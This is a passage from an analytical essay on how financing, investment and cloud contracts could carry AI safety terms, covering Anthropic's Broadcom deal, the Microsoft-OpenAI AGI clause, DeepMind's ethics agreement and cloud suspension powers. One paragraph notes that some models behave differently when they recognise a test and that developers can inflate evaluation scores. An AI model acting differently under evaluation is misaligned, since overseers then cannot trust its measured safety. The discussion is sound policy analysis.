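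One rule in the exhibits does work the way a safety term should, but it concerns loyalty. Anthropic created a class of voting shares for employees, and a holder who goes to work for a rival loses them. Others can usually confirm that the holder has changed jobs, and the penalty is automatic, so nobody has to sue or prove a loss. Anthropic and its lawyers evidently know how to write a self-executing rule about conduct they care about.

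The bankers' announcements are no more informative about safety. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a further $63 billion in financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. A Bank of America executive mentioned responsibility, saying that "advancing AI responsibly requires turning ambitious technology plans into tangible compute infrastructure".

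### The price of a Broadcom breach

The Broadcom agreement is the most useful of the three for a drafter, because Anthropic already has to pay more under it after a breach. Anthropic's subsidiary has committed about $125.2 billion to lease chips over five years. Under a separate agreement, effective 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that rent in notes.

Any notes Anthropic issues during a Breach Period carry 13% interest instead of the usual 9%. On $1 billion of notes, the extra four percentage points come to $40 million in the first year, before compounding. If the notes stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe about $335 million more than at 9%.

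The normal rate of 9% is roughly what the market would have charged Anthropic anyway, so 13% is a real penalty. According to Semafor, before Anthropic went public, lenders were discussing a rate of 8.75% to 9% for a small part of its chip debt backed by its own credit. The part that Broadcom guaranteed was to pay only 4.75% to 5%.

The breaches described in published accounts are commercial. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some failures to pay or perform could make a large part of the lease due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. A Breach Period most likely starts with a failure of that kind, such as missed rent. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the theft of a model or a reckless release would start one.

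It might if this agreement contains a promise to comply with the law, as leases and loan agreements often do. If a statute then requires Anthropic to report serious incidents, failing to report one could also breach its contract with Broadcom. Lawmakers could therefore add a safety term to old contracts without anyone renegotiating them. But lenders usually limit such promises to violations that threaten the borrower's finances, so a late report that led only to a small fine would probably not breach the contract.

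The higher rate has a gap that a safety version should not copy. It applies to notes that Anthropic issues during the breach, while older notes apparently keep their 9%. Anthropic could avoid the higher rate by paying the rent in cash until the breach ends. It told investors it did not expect to sell any notes before its share offering, and since then it has had plenty of cash.

Making the lease fall due at once would hurt Anthropic far more than an extra $40 million charge. But Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for computing chips in 2027, so it would hesitate to demand tens of billions of dollars over a late safety report or another minor lapse, though the threat would be believable after months of missed rent. The extra $40 million is small enough that Broadcom might actually charge it.

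### OpenAI's investors also set conditions

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has raised money this way. Its backers have set at least three kinds of conditions, and their filings and announcements describe the main terms.

According to an October 2025 filing by AMD, a chip company, its customer OpenAI received a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy the shares in stages as it purchases AMD chips, from the first gigawatt of capacity up to six. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. At $600 each, the shares would be worth $96 billion in total. Both companies thought these conditions were precise enough to sign, even though each stage combines several tests and one of them depends on the stock market.

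Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. Journalists had reported shortly before the announcement that the later money might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Unlike a listing, which is a public event with a date, general intelligence is about as hard to define as safety. If the reports were right, negotiators at both companies were at least willing to discuss a condition that is hard to define.

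SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set the condition most relevant to safety. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but warned in its announcement that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI was then a for-profit business controlled by a non-profit, with limits on what investors could earn. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation without those limits, and received the rest of SoftBank's money by the end of December.

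SoftBank thus made up to $20 billion depend on a change in how an AI company governs itself, and the change happened on time. This does not show that SoftBank caused the change, since OpenAI wanted the new structure anyway and other investors were also pressing for it. The episode is still a counterexample to the claim that funding conditions only work for quantities like revenue. It is less encouraging about what investors push for, because the condition rewarded OpenAI for removing the limits on profit it had adopted to keep its mission ahead of its investors' returns.

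### Interest that depends on good behaviour

Lenders outside AI already link interest rates to social goals. In a sustainability-linked loan, the borrower pays a slightly lower rate if it meets a target, such as cutting carbon emissions, and a slightly higher one if it misses. Sustainability-linked bonds usually include only the increase.

The mechanism can work without a lawsuit. Enel, an Italian energy company, promised bondholders that by the end of 2023 it would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of power it generated. It reported 160 grams, and the interest rate on several bonds rose by a quarter of a percentage point. Enel blamed the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the Italian government had coal plants generate more power, but the increase still applied because it depended only on the emissions figure.

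Sustainability-linked lending has a poor record overall. Meeting or missing a target usually changes a loan's interest rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point. On $1 billion, five hundredths of a point comes to $500,000 a year, an eightieth of the Broadcom difference. In June 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority told lenders that it was worried about weak incentives, unambitious targets and conflicts of interest, since some bankers' pay depended on how much of this lending they arranged. Kölbel and Lambillon, in an early study of sustainability-linked bonds, found that on average issuers saved more interest at the outset than they would have to pay for missing the target.

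The parties to these loans chose the targets themselves, and both gained from a target that looked demanding but was easy to meet. A developer and its investor would have the same incentive. An analyst with public data on the whole industry can at least spot an easy emissions target, but few outsiders could judge whether a test for biological misuse is demanding.

### Drafting a safety-linked rate

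A safety-linked version of the Broadcom notes could include this term: "If the Company releases a Covered Model before a Listed Evaluator has delivered its report, the rate on all outstanding notes rises by four percentage points from the date of release until 90 days after delivery." The increase would apply to old notes as well as new ones, which closes the gap in Broadcom's terms. Because it would last until 90 days after delivery, the developer could not escape it by getting a report the morning after release.

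The higher rate might have to apply to billions of dollars of notes to match the sales a developer could lose by delaying a model. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $90 million a day, so the extra $40 million a year in interest on $1 billion of notes is less than half a day's sales. If an evaluation delayed a new model by three weeks, and the model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the developer would lose about $189 million in sales. The extra interest would match that only if the developer paid the higher rate for a full year on nearly $5 billion of notes. This estimate ignores the cost of serving the extra customers, which would reduce the loss, and the chance of permanently losing customers to a rival, which would increase it. A penalty of a few hundredths of a point, as in most sustainability-linked loans, would be negligible.

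A deposit would be a better basis for the charge than rent notes, which the developer can stop using. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more in some circumstances. A developer could make a similar deposit at signing and forfeit part of it for each release without a report. The investor would then not have to collect from a company that was disputing the claim or had run out of money.

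Who receives the penalty affects whether anyone enforces it. A lender that keeps the extra interest has a reason to insist on it that an ordinary shareholder lacks. But the lender also profits from breaches, so it might not mind a few. Paying the money to an independent safety research fund would remove that profit, but also the lender's reason to enforce the penalty. It is probably better to let the lender keep the money and make the increase automatic. The lender would then have to give up money to forgive a breach, and a listed company would find it difficult to keep a large waiver out of its accounts.

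A lender would be more willing to enforce the conditions if it owned no shares, because it would want its money back and gain little from an early release. Amazon is the most extreme case of the opposite. Its shares and rollover notes in Anthropic were together worth about $289 billion at the offering price, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost it about $2.9 billion. Amazon would probably not risk that to collect $40 million. Broadcom is in between, since it bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering, can convert its notes into more, and earns much more from the lease than it could from penalties.

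### Paying for a test result

A more ambitious condition would tie the payment to the result of an evaluation rather than to its delivery. Google pays when revenue passes a threshold, so it might seem natural for an investor to pay when a model scores below a set level of dangerous capability.

However, a developer can improve a score without making the model safer. It could train the model to refuse questions like those in the test, run the test many times and submit the best result, or choose an evaluator known for lenient methods. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Companies manipulate revenue too, but auditors have had a long time to learn the usual tricks, and executives can go to prison for false accounts. Evaluators of AI models have nothing like that experience or legal backing. If billions of dollars depended on one score, it would soon become less informative,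 including to the developer's own safety staff, who most need an accurate measurement.

Charging for incidents creates a different problem. If the interest rate rises whenever the developer reports a theft of its model weights, the developer has a reason not to look for thefts, or to report one that nobody else has noticed. It would be better for the rate to stay the same after a prompt report and rise only if the developer is found to have concealed an incident it knew about. Concealment may never come out unless a regulator, whistleblower or customer exposes it, so the charge for it should be much larger than the charge for a late evaluation.

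The remaining option is to pay the developer for commissioning the evaluation, giving the evaluator proper access, and reporting incidents on time. This is a modest use for a milestone payment, but probably the only one that wouldn't damage what it measured. A developer could still qualify for the payment with a shallow report. An agreed list of evaluators and a minimum period of access would help, as would paying the evaluator from a fund that the developer does not control.

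### How far the comparison goes

The agreements show that safety conditions would not be too complicated for a fast-moving deal. A duty to deliver a report before release is simple compared with AMD's warrant or Amazon's rollover notes. These companies also accept uncertainty in their deals. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing arrangements that still depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone can terminate.

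These deals do not show that anyone wants a safety condition. Google benefits when Anthropic's revenue grows, and Amazon benefits when Anthropic uses more capacity, so the parties agreed on the aim and argued only about numbers. A safety condition asks the developer to accept delay and the investor to accept lower returns, largely for the benefit of people outside the deal. Workable wording won't give them a reason to do that. The obvious sources of a motive are a law that makes investors share the liability, or an investor that cares about safety for its own sake and has enough money for developers to take its terms seriously.

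Such an investor would also have to invest early. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, including some from existing shareholders. The company received about $91.6 billion of the proceeds, before fees. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia made the largest of these purchases, at $10 billion each, and Google's reduced the amount it still had to offer under its linked financing. If that financing is the $30 billion with the revenue targets, as seems likely, about $20 billion is left. Adding the $15 billion that Amazon had available in June gives roughly $35 billion of conditional money, compared with the nearly $118 billion that Anthropic received in a single day, which no investor can now withhold.

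## Safety terms that were negotiated: DeepMind and OpenAI

Two AI developers asked for protective terms before they had taken much money from a large company. DeepMind, a London laboratory, negotiated for much of 2013 before Google bought it in January 2014. OpenAI was still mainly a research laboratory when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. Both worried about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each reportedly got a contract that kept such a system out of its backer's sole control. There is no sign that either used those rights, and OpenAI gave up its own in April 2026.

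### What Google promised DeepMind

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind. According to Hodson's article *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by making games, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could be demanding. The Economist's magazine *1843* published the article in 2019. It drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and is still the main evidence of what the two companies signed.

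The best-known term was an ethics board, which Google promised to set up to ensure that it always deployed its technology fairly. Seven years later, The Verge noted that the board's membership and scope had always been unclear.

Hodson found that the promise was backed by a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the companies signed in the year before the sale. Senior London barristers drew up the agreement, which stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. If DeepMind ever created AGI, the Ethics Board would control the core technology. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the text has never become public.

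The evidence for a ban on military use is weaker. TIME reported in 2024 that when Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's leaders made it promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Hodson's description of the Review Agreement includes no such ban, so the promise may not have been a contract term. Google's public AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons, but Google removed that pledge in February 2025. If DeepMind had a contractual right to object, nobody is known to have used it.

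Even if Hodson's sources were entirely right, the agreement had a serious weakness. Google owned all of DeepMind after the sale, so it could replace the directors who would decide whether DeepMind sued Google. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can also rewrite a contract between them whenever the parent likes. The barristers could have solved this by giving someone outside the group a right to enforce the agreement, which English law allows, or by requiring the Ethics Board's consent to any amendment. It isn't known whether they did.

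As board members, the founders might have resisted a change, but they were also employees with a lot of money at stake. Hodson estimated Hassabis's shares were worth around £100 million, and a source said Alphabet, Google's parent, had delayed the founders' payouts by two years. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so it couldn't easily have managed without Google. Its best protection was probably its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, because Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple.

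### Hospitals with a right to refuse

The first real test of DeepMind's independence concerned patient records. In 2016 the company set up a health division under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and appointed an outside panel to review the division's work.

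Panel member Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed at a request to give its members the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it because members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. The standard venture capital forms don't give investors that power, but panel members could only use it to complain.

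In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Neither Suleyman's promise nor the panel could prevent the move, but DeepMind accepted that none of its contracts with the hospitals would pass to Google without the hospital's consent. Most of the hospitals agreed in 2019, but one, in Yeovil, did not. A hospital could refuse without proving a loss or waiting for DeepMind to confront its owner. The Review Agreement would have been much stronger if an outsider had held a similar right over AGI.

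DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure, so they evidently wanted more protection than they had. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to The Verge's account of that report, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work, and the report did not explain the status of the 2014 ethics board.

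Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 and sells the merged laboratory's models as Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, DeepMind's third founder. The council is a committee inside the company it advises, though it may still do useful work. Nobody has announced that the Review Agreement ended. Its main term applies only once AGI exists, so in theory it could still bind Google. Its first public test might be a dispute over whether a future version of Gemini counts as AGI.

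### The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI remained a separate company, so, unlike DeepMind, it could have taken its backer to court. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI had taken the wording almost unchanged from its 2018 charter.

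The Information reported that OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had reached AGI and could then cut off Microsoft's access. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. GeekWire, a technology news site that followed the trial, writes that Microsoft might have been cut off from future models. This narrower account fits better with OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, which offered Microsoft a licence to some "pre-AGI technologies". On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on older models while OpenAI kept the new one to itself.

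Published accounts of the contract mention no duty to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. The AGI clause determined who would control a very powerful system, but it did not require either company to be careful. Such a clause helps with safety only if OpenAI's non-profit board would have handled the system better than Microsoft.

The clause's main strength as drafting was that the licence would stop covering new technology without OpenAI having to prove a loss or collect any money. However, the trigger was one party's judgement about the phrase "most economically valuable work", which experts could dispute for years. A declaration would probably have led straight to a lawsuit over what the phrase meant.

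According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. They were far more worried about Google. In a memo to Microsoft's board that June, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the finance chief, Amy Hood, warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. A developer may find it easiest to get a safety term when the other side thinks the term will never apply, but the other side is likely to ask for changes once it looks as if the term might.

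Microsoft also obtained an effective veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included mergers, payments to partners and changes to OpenAI's structure, but nothing in the reported list covers releasing a model. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company never rejected a request.

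### AGI as a sum of money

By 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a much more concrete definition of AGI. Under their agreement that year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. This comes from a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted by Willison, on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

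This would be easier for an accountant to apply than the charter's wording, although judging whether a system can generate a profit still takes some forecasting. But the two definitions measure quite different things. A model that could shut down a power grid might never earn $100 billion, and a popular, fairly harmless assistant could earn that much from subscriptions and advertising.

The definition also made the clause much less threatening to Microsoft. The $100 billion came from OpenAI's limits on investors' returns, so Microsoft's access would end only when OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors everything they were due. In 2019, Hood had written that the original limit was "larger than 90% of public companies" and perhaps not "terribly constraining". Microsoft would still have lost something, because it also made money by selling products based on OpenAI's models and by renting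 computers to OpenAI. Hood expected the rentals to be worth far more than the investment.

### An expert panel and "appropriate safety guardrails"

Microsoft had its best chance to rewrite the clause in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered that change. OpenAI also had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year to receive SoftBank's full investment, which probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and allowed 45 days to settle the terms.

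OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that Microsoft supported the restructuring and had received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and now include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

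A declaration of AGI still had consequences, but most of them were financial. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end, though they were due to expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep the model weights and the code needed to run them. The clause was originally meant to keep AGI away from Microsoft's commercial business, and it had therefore largely lost its purpose six months before the companies dropped it.

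The panel mainly protected Microsoft against a premature claim of AGI, because OpenAI would save money by declaring it. Having an outsider check a trigger that OpenAI had previously judged alone still looks like an improvement. But the panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so the announced terms gave it no way to raise the matter if OpenAI built a dangerous system and chose to say nothing. The announcement also did not say who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see.

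The only safety condition that the announcement attaches to Microsoft's licence is "appropriate safety guardrails". The full agreement may define this phrase, but the announcement does not specify who decides what is appropriate or what happens if Microsoft ignores that decision. A usable condition might have suspended Microsoft's right to run a new model until a named evaluator had tested it on Microsoft's systems.

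Another term had a more precise trigger, computing power, which can be counted. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". The thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, and the announcement didn't explain what would happen if Microsoft crossed one. They may have been meant to stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own technology. OpenAI could also now publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". These criteria may have been meant to keep dangerous models private or to protect the value of Microsoft's licence.

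### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, the day Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in their own relationship had changed. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it would remain the same.

By then, declaring AGI might have been very profitable for OpenAI. If press reports about Amazon's conditions were right, reaching AGI was one of the events that could release most of Amazon's money. A declaration would also have ended the payments to Microsoft, if the expert panel agreed. The Amazon contract may have defined AGI differently, but in at least one contract, and perhaps both, enormous payments depended on a judgment about what a system could do. That would have made it hard for anyone at OpenAI to give an honest scientific opinion on whether a system was AGI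 without involving lawyers.

Two months later, on 27 April, the day the Musk trial began, the companies announced that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and GeekWire reported that the companies had removed it. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's licence would still last until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

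The April terms that Willison quotes don't mention safety guardrails, so it is unclear whether that condition survived. The two companies did not need anyone else's agreement to remove a clause that one of them had presented seven years earlier as part of a plan to benefit humanity.

### Safeguard or bargaining chip

There is good evidence that OpenAI's founders originally meant the clause as a safeguard. In its 2018 term sheet, an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI warned investors that the duty to the mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". A licence that stopped at AGI fits those warnings. If the technology became powerful enough to upend the economy, the non-profit could decide what to do with it, and investors would have no claim beyond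 their capped returns. Musk, who had left by then, worried about the opposite outcome. In 2023 he wrote to advisers that Microsoft might have "de facto control over AGI".

The case for calling the clause a commercial tool rests on how the companies used it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues never used it to keep a model from Microsoft. They bargained it away, mostly for commercial concessions: Microsoft's support for the restructuring, the freedom to use other clouds and a limit on revenue payments. Microsoft had an obvious reason to make concessions, because the clause could have ended its access to OpenAI's technology just as that technology became most valuable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted to be sure of access to the technology. In April 2022 he had written that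 he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

The board's independence was also doubtful. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, he and Nadella exchanged messages about who should sit on the new board, which would inherit the power to declare AGI. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Even if that is true, he was commenting on the people who would decide whether to declare AGI, and Microsoft had the most to lose if they did.

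Both readings can be true. The clause probably began as a sincere attempt to protect the mission, then became a bargaining chip because it was valuable and OpenAI was allowed to sell it. A safety term worth billions of dollars to the other party will attract offers. OpenAI could have asked for other protections in exchange, such as a right to inspect Microsoft's safeguards or suspend an unsafe deployment. Perhaps it did, in unannounced terms, but the phrase about guardrails is the only public sign of this.

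Losing the clause had some benefit for safety. The clause had given OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft one to resist. Now that the payments no longer depend on that declaration, researchers at both companies can discuss how capable a model is with less money at stake in how they describe it. The clause would also have been a late safeguard, since a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers well before it outperforms people at most jobs.

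### A second key for releases

OpenAI's founders had once discussed a more direct control. In October 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that the two of them form a Safety Board to act as a "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". The following month he proposed a rule that any technology that might compromise humanity's safety would need the board's consent before release. He wanted to write the rule into the new laboratory's bylaws and mention it in the researchers' employment contracts. Musk objected to the overall structure, mainly because it looked like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran.

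The Deployment Safety Board was the part of the Microsoft partnership that came closest to requiring both companies' approval for a model's release. In October 2023, ahead of a British summit on AI safety, Microsoft described it as a joint board with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and the board would review any model that crossed one before its first release. Some coverage of the trial describes the board as OpenAI's own; Futurism, for instance, calls it an internal safety board. The published accounts don't list its members or explain how it would settle a disagreement between the two companies.

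Its legal basis is just as uncertain. Each of Microsoft's investments came with a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous summary of the court filings. A duty to submit models to the board would fit naturally in one of them, but no published account places it there. The legal basis determines whether a company that skipped the review breached a contract or only ignored a shared procedure that it could have changed anyway.

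Microsoft apparently deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that this happened, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, made a similar allegation to The New York Times in 2024, which Microsoft disputed when the paper asked. Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman, *The Optimist*, dates the India test to late 2022. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

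That is a poor way to discover a breach. The board could have required both companies to log each deployment and send the log to OpenAI's directors. Microsoft ran the service, so without such a report OpenAI might not have known which model people in India were using.

The other disputed review involved OpenAI's own conduct. Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, and Futurism reports that she answered "no". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

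Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. She testified that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She then sent the model to the board anyway, according to AI Directory. Her testimony is about a private conversation, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers. The review took place because Murati was suspicious enough to check with Kwon. A written rule that only the general counsel could grant an exemption, and had to send Microsoft a copy, would have made that check unnecessary.

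### No contractual remedy

No report or testimony describes a contractual remedy for the deployment in India. OpenAI is not known to have claimed damages, suspended Microsoft's licence or even sent a formal notice of breach. Damages would have been hard to prove, because an early test in one country probably cost OpenAI nothing.

OpenAI also had strong reasons not to punish Microsoft for launching a product too soon. The companies had been negotiating a new investment since the summer of 2022, and Microsoft put in $10 billion in January 2023. Murati's notes from 2022 record that the goal staff mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach that target to justify the next investment. The target was an informal version of the revenue milestones in Google's agreement with Anthropic, and it put the same pressure on OpenAI.

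The consequences of the episode fell on Altman. TechCrunch describes the deployment in India as one of the warning signs that led the non-profit board to dismiss him. A missed safety review therefore contributed to the board's complaint about his candour. Microsoft, which had reportedly skipped the review, helped to reverse the dismissal by offering to hire OpenAI's staff, and ended up with more influence over OpenAI's board than before.

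The trial did not supply a remedy either. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether Altman and others had unjustly enriched themselves, and neither claim depended on the rules of the Deployment Safety Board. In its defence, Microsoft argued that OpenAI had assured it by contract that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights. These assurances were ordinary representations, and the people using an unreviewed model in India had no comparable promise to rely on.

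A better contract would have made Microsoft's access to each new model depend on the board's written approval, so that OpenAI could withhold something Microsoft wanted. Withholding a model might still have been difficult, because Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and the weights of GPT-4 were presumably already in its data centres. OpenAI would have needed technical controls as well as a contract, such as encryption keys that it released only after the review.

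## Computing power as leverage

When Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India too early, OpenAI could do little to stop it, because the model was on Microsoft's machines. A cloud provider is better placed to stop a developer that rents its machines, because it can disconnect the customer first and argue about the contract afterwards. It doesn't have to prove a loss or persuade a judge to act before a launch. This helps safety only if the provider has a rule that covers the danger, learns of the danger in time, and is willing to upset a customer that may pay it billions of dollars a year.

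### From a rule to a disconnected server

An acceptable use policy lists what a provider's customers may not do with its service. The policy is part of the main contract, so violating it breaches the contract. The provider might detect a violation through its own monitoring, or hear of it from a victim, a journalist or the police. It normally asks the customer to fix the problem. If the customer refuses, or the matter is urgent, the provider suspends some or all of the service. Service can resume once the customer has fixed the problem. If the provider terminates the contract instead, the customer has to move its data elsewhere.

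A US court has let a cloud provider cut off a customer at short notice. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave Parler, a social network, about a day's warning before cutting it off over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service because the agreement let AWS act at once where it had grounds to suspend. Parler was offline for about a month.

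The three largest cloud providers publish standard terms that differ mainly in how much warning they promise customers. The table compares the terms as of 2025.

| Clause | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule closest to AI safety | No encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm | No use where a failure of the service could kill or badly injure someone, unless the customer follows extra conditions | No illegal, invasive or fraudulent use, with separate limits on high-risk activities |
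| Suspension | Immediately on notice, for a breach, a security risk or possible liability | Only as far as reasonably necessary, with reasonable notice unless the case is urgent | After 24 hours to correct a policy violation, or immediately to protect Google's systems or obey the law |
| Provider's exit without a reason | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice, but existing subscriptions run to the end of their term | 30 days' notice |
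| Access to customer content | Only to run the service or obey the law | Only to provide the service and for limited related purposes | Only on the customer's instructions or where the law requires |

None of these policies requires a customer to test a model before release, report a theft of weights or stop training at some level of capability. The Azure rule on death and injury is mostly about reliability, and is meant for cases such as a hospital connecting a ventilator to a server that might fail. A developer could train a model very good at designing pathogens without breaking any of the three policies, at least until somebody used the model to commit a crime. AWS has a stricter policy for its own AI services, which forbids using them for a lethal function in a weapon without human control, but that policy doesn't cover a developer that only rents machines.

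AWS's terms give it the most freedom to suspend customers, since they cover any activity that "could" expose AWS or anyone else to liability. A lawyer could argue that this wording covers a dangerous model. Google's 24-hour period is fairer to a customer that has made an innocent mistake, but it is long enough for a customer to copy model weights to another provider.

A customer as large as Anthropic negotiates its own contract, which may replace any of these clauses. Anthropic has not filed its cloud contracts, so the standard terms indicate only where the negotiations probably started.

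### What a provider can see of a training run

A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much electricity they draw, and it can measure how much data moves between the machines. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic among them as they combine their results. Answering users' questions takes smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the working day. A provider can therefore often tell training from ordinary use without looking at the customer's files.

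A cloud provider can also estimate the size of a customer's training run. Suppose a customer uses all of the roughly 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training software might achieve 40% of that speed, so the whole cluster would perform about 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in about 13 days.

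A cloud provider usually can't see the training data, the code, the finished weights or the results of any safety tests. Much of this restriction is deliberate. AWS designed its main server system so that its own staff cannot log in and read a customer's memory, and it promises this in its terms. Customers want this protection, and anyone worried about stolen weights should too, because an engineer who can inspect a model for safety can also copy it. But it means a provider could confirm that a huge training run took place without knowing whether the resulting model was dangerous.

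A safety term in a compute contract should therefore be based on what the provider can measure. The developer could promise to give notice before any run above 10²⁶ operations and to deliver an evaluator's report within a set period after the run ends. The provider could verify the first duty with its own meters and the second by checking whether the report arrived. A developer could split a run among several clouds to stay below the threshold, although slow connections between distant sites make this expensive. The contract could address this by counting the developer's computing from all suppliers, but the provider would then have to trust the developer's figures.

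### How a developer's rules reach a cloud's customers

Cloud companies also sell access to developers' models. A bank that wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic or through its existing cloud account. If it buys through the cloud account, it accepts the cloud company's terms and, usually, Anthropic's as well, including Anthropic's usage policy. The bank must then make its staff and customers follow these terms. Lawyers call them pass-through terms because each buyer in the chain takes on the duty and passes it down.

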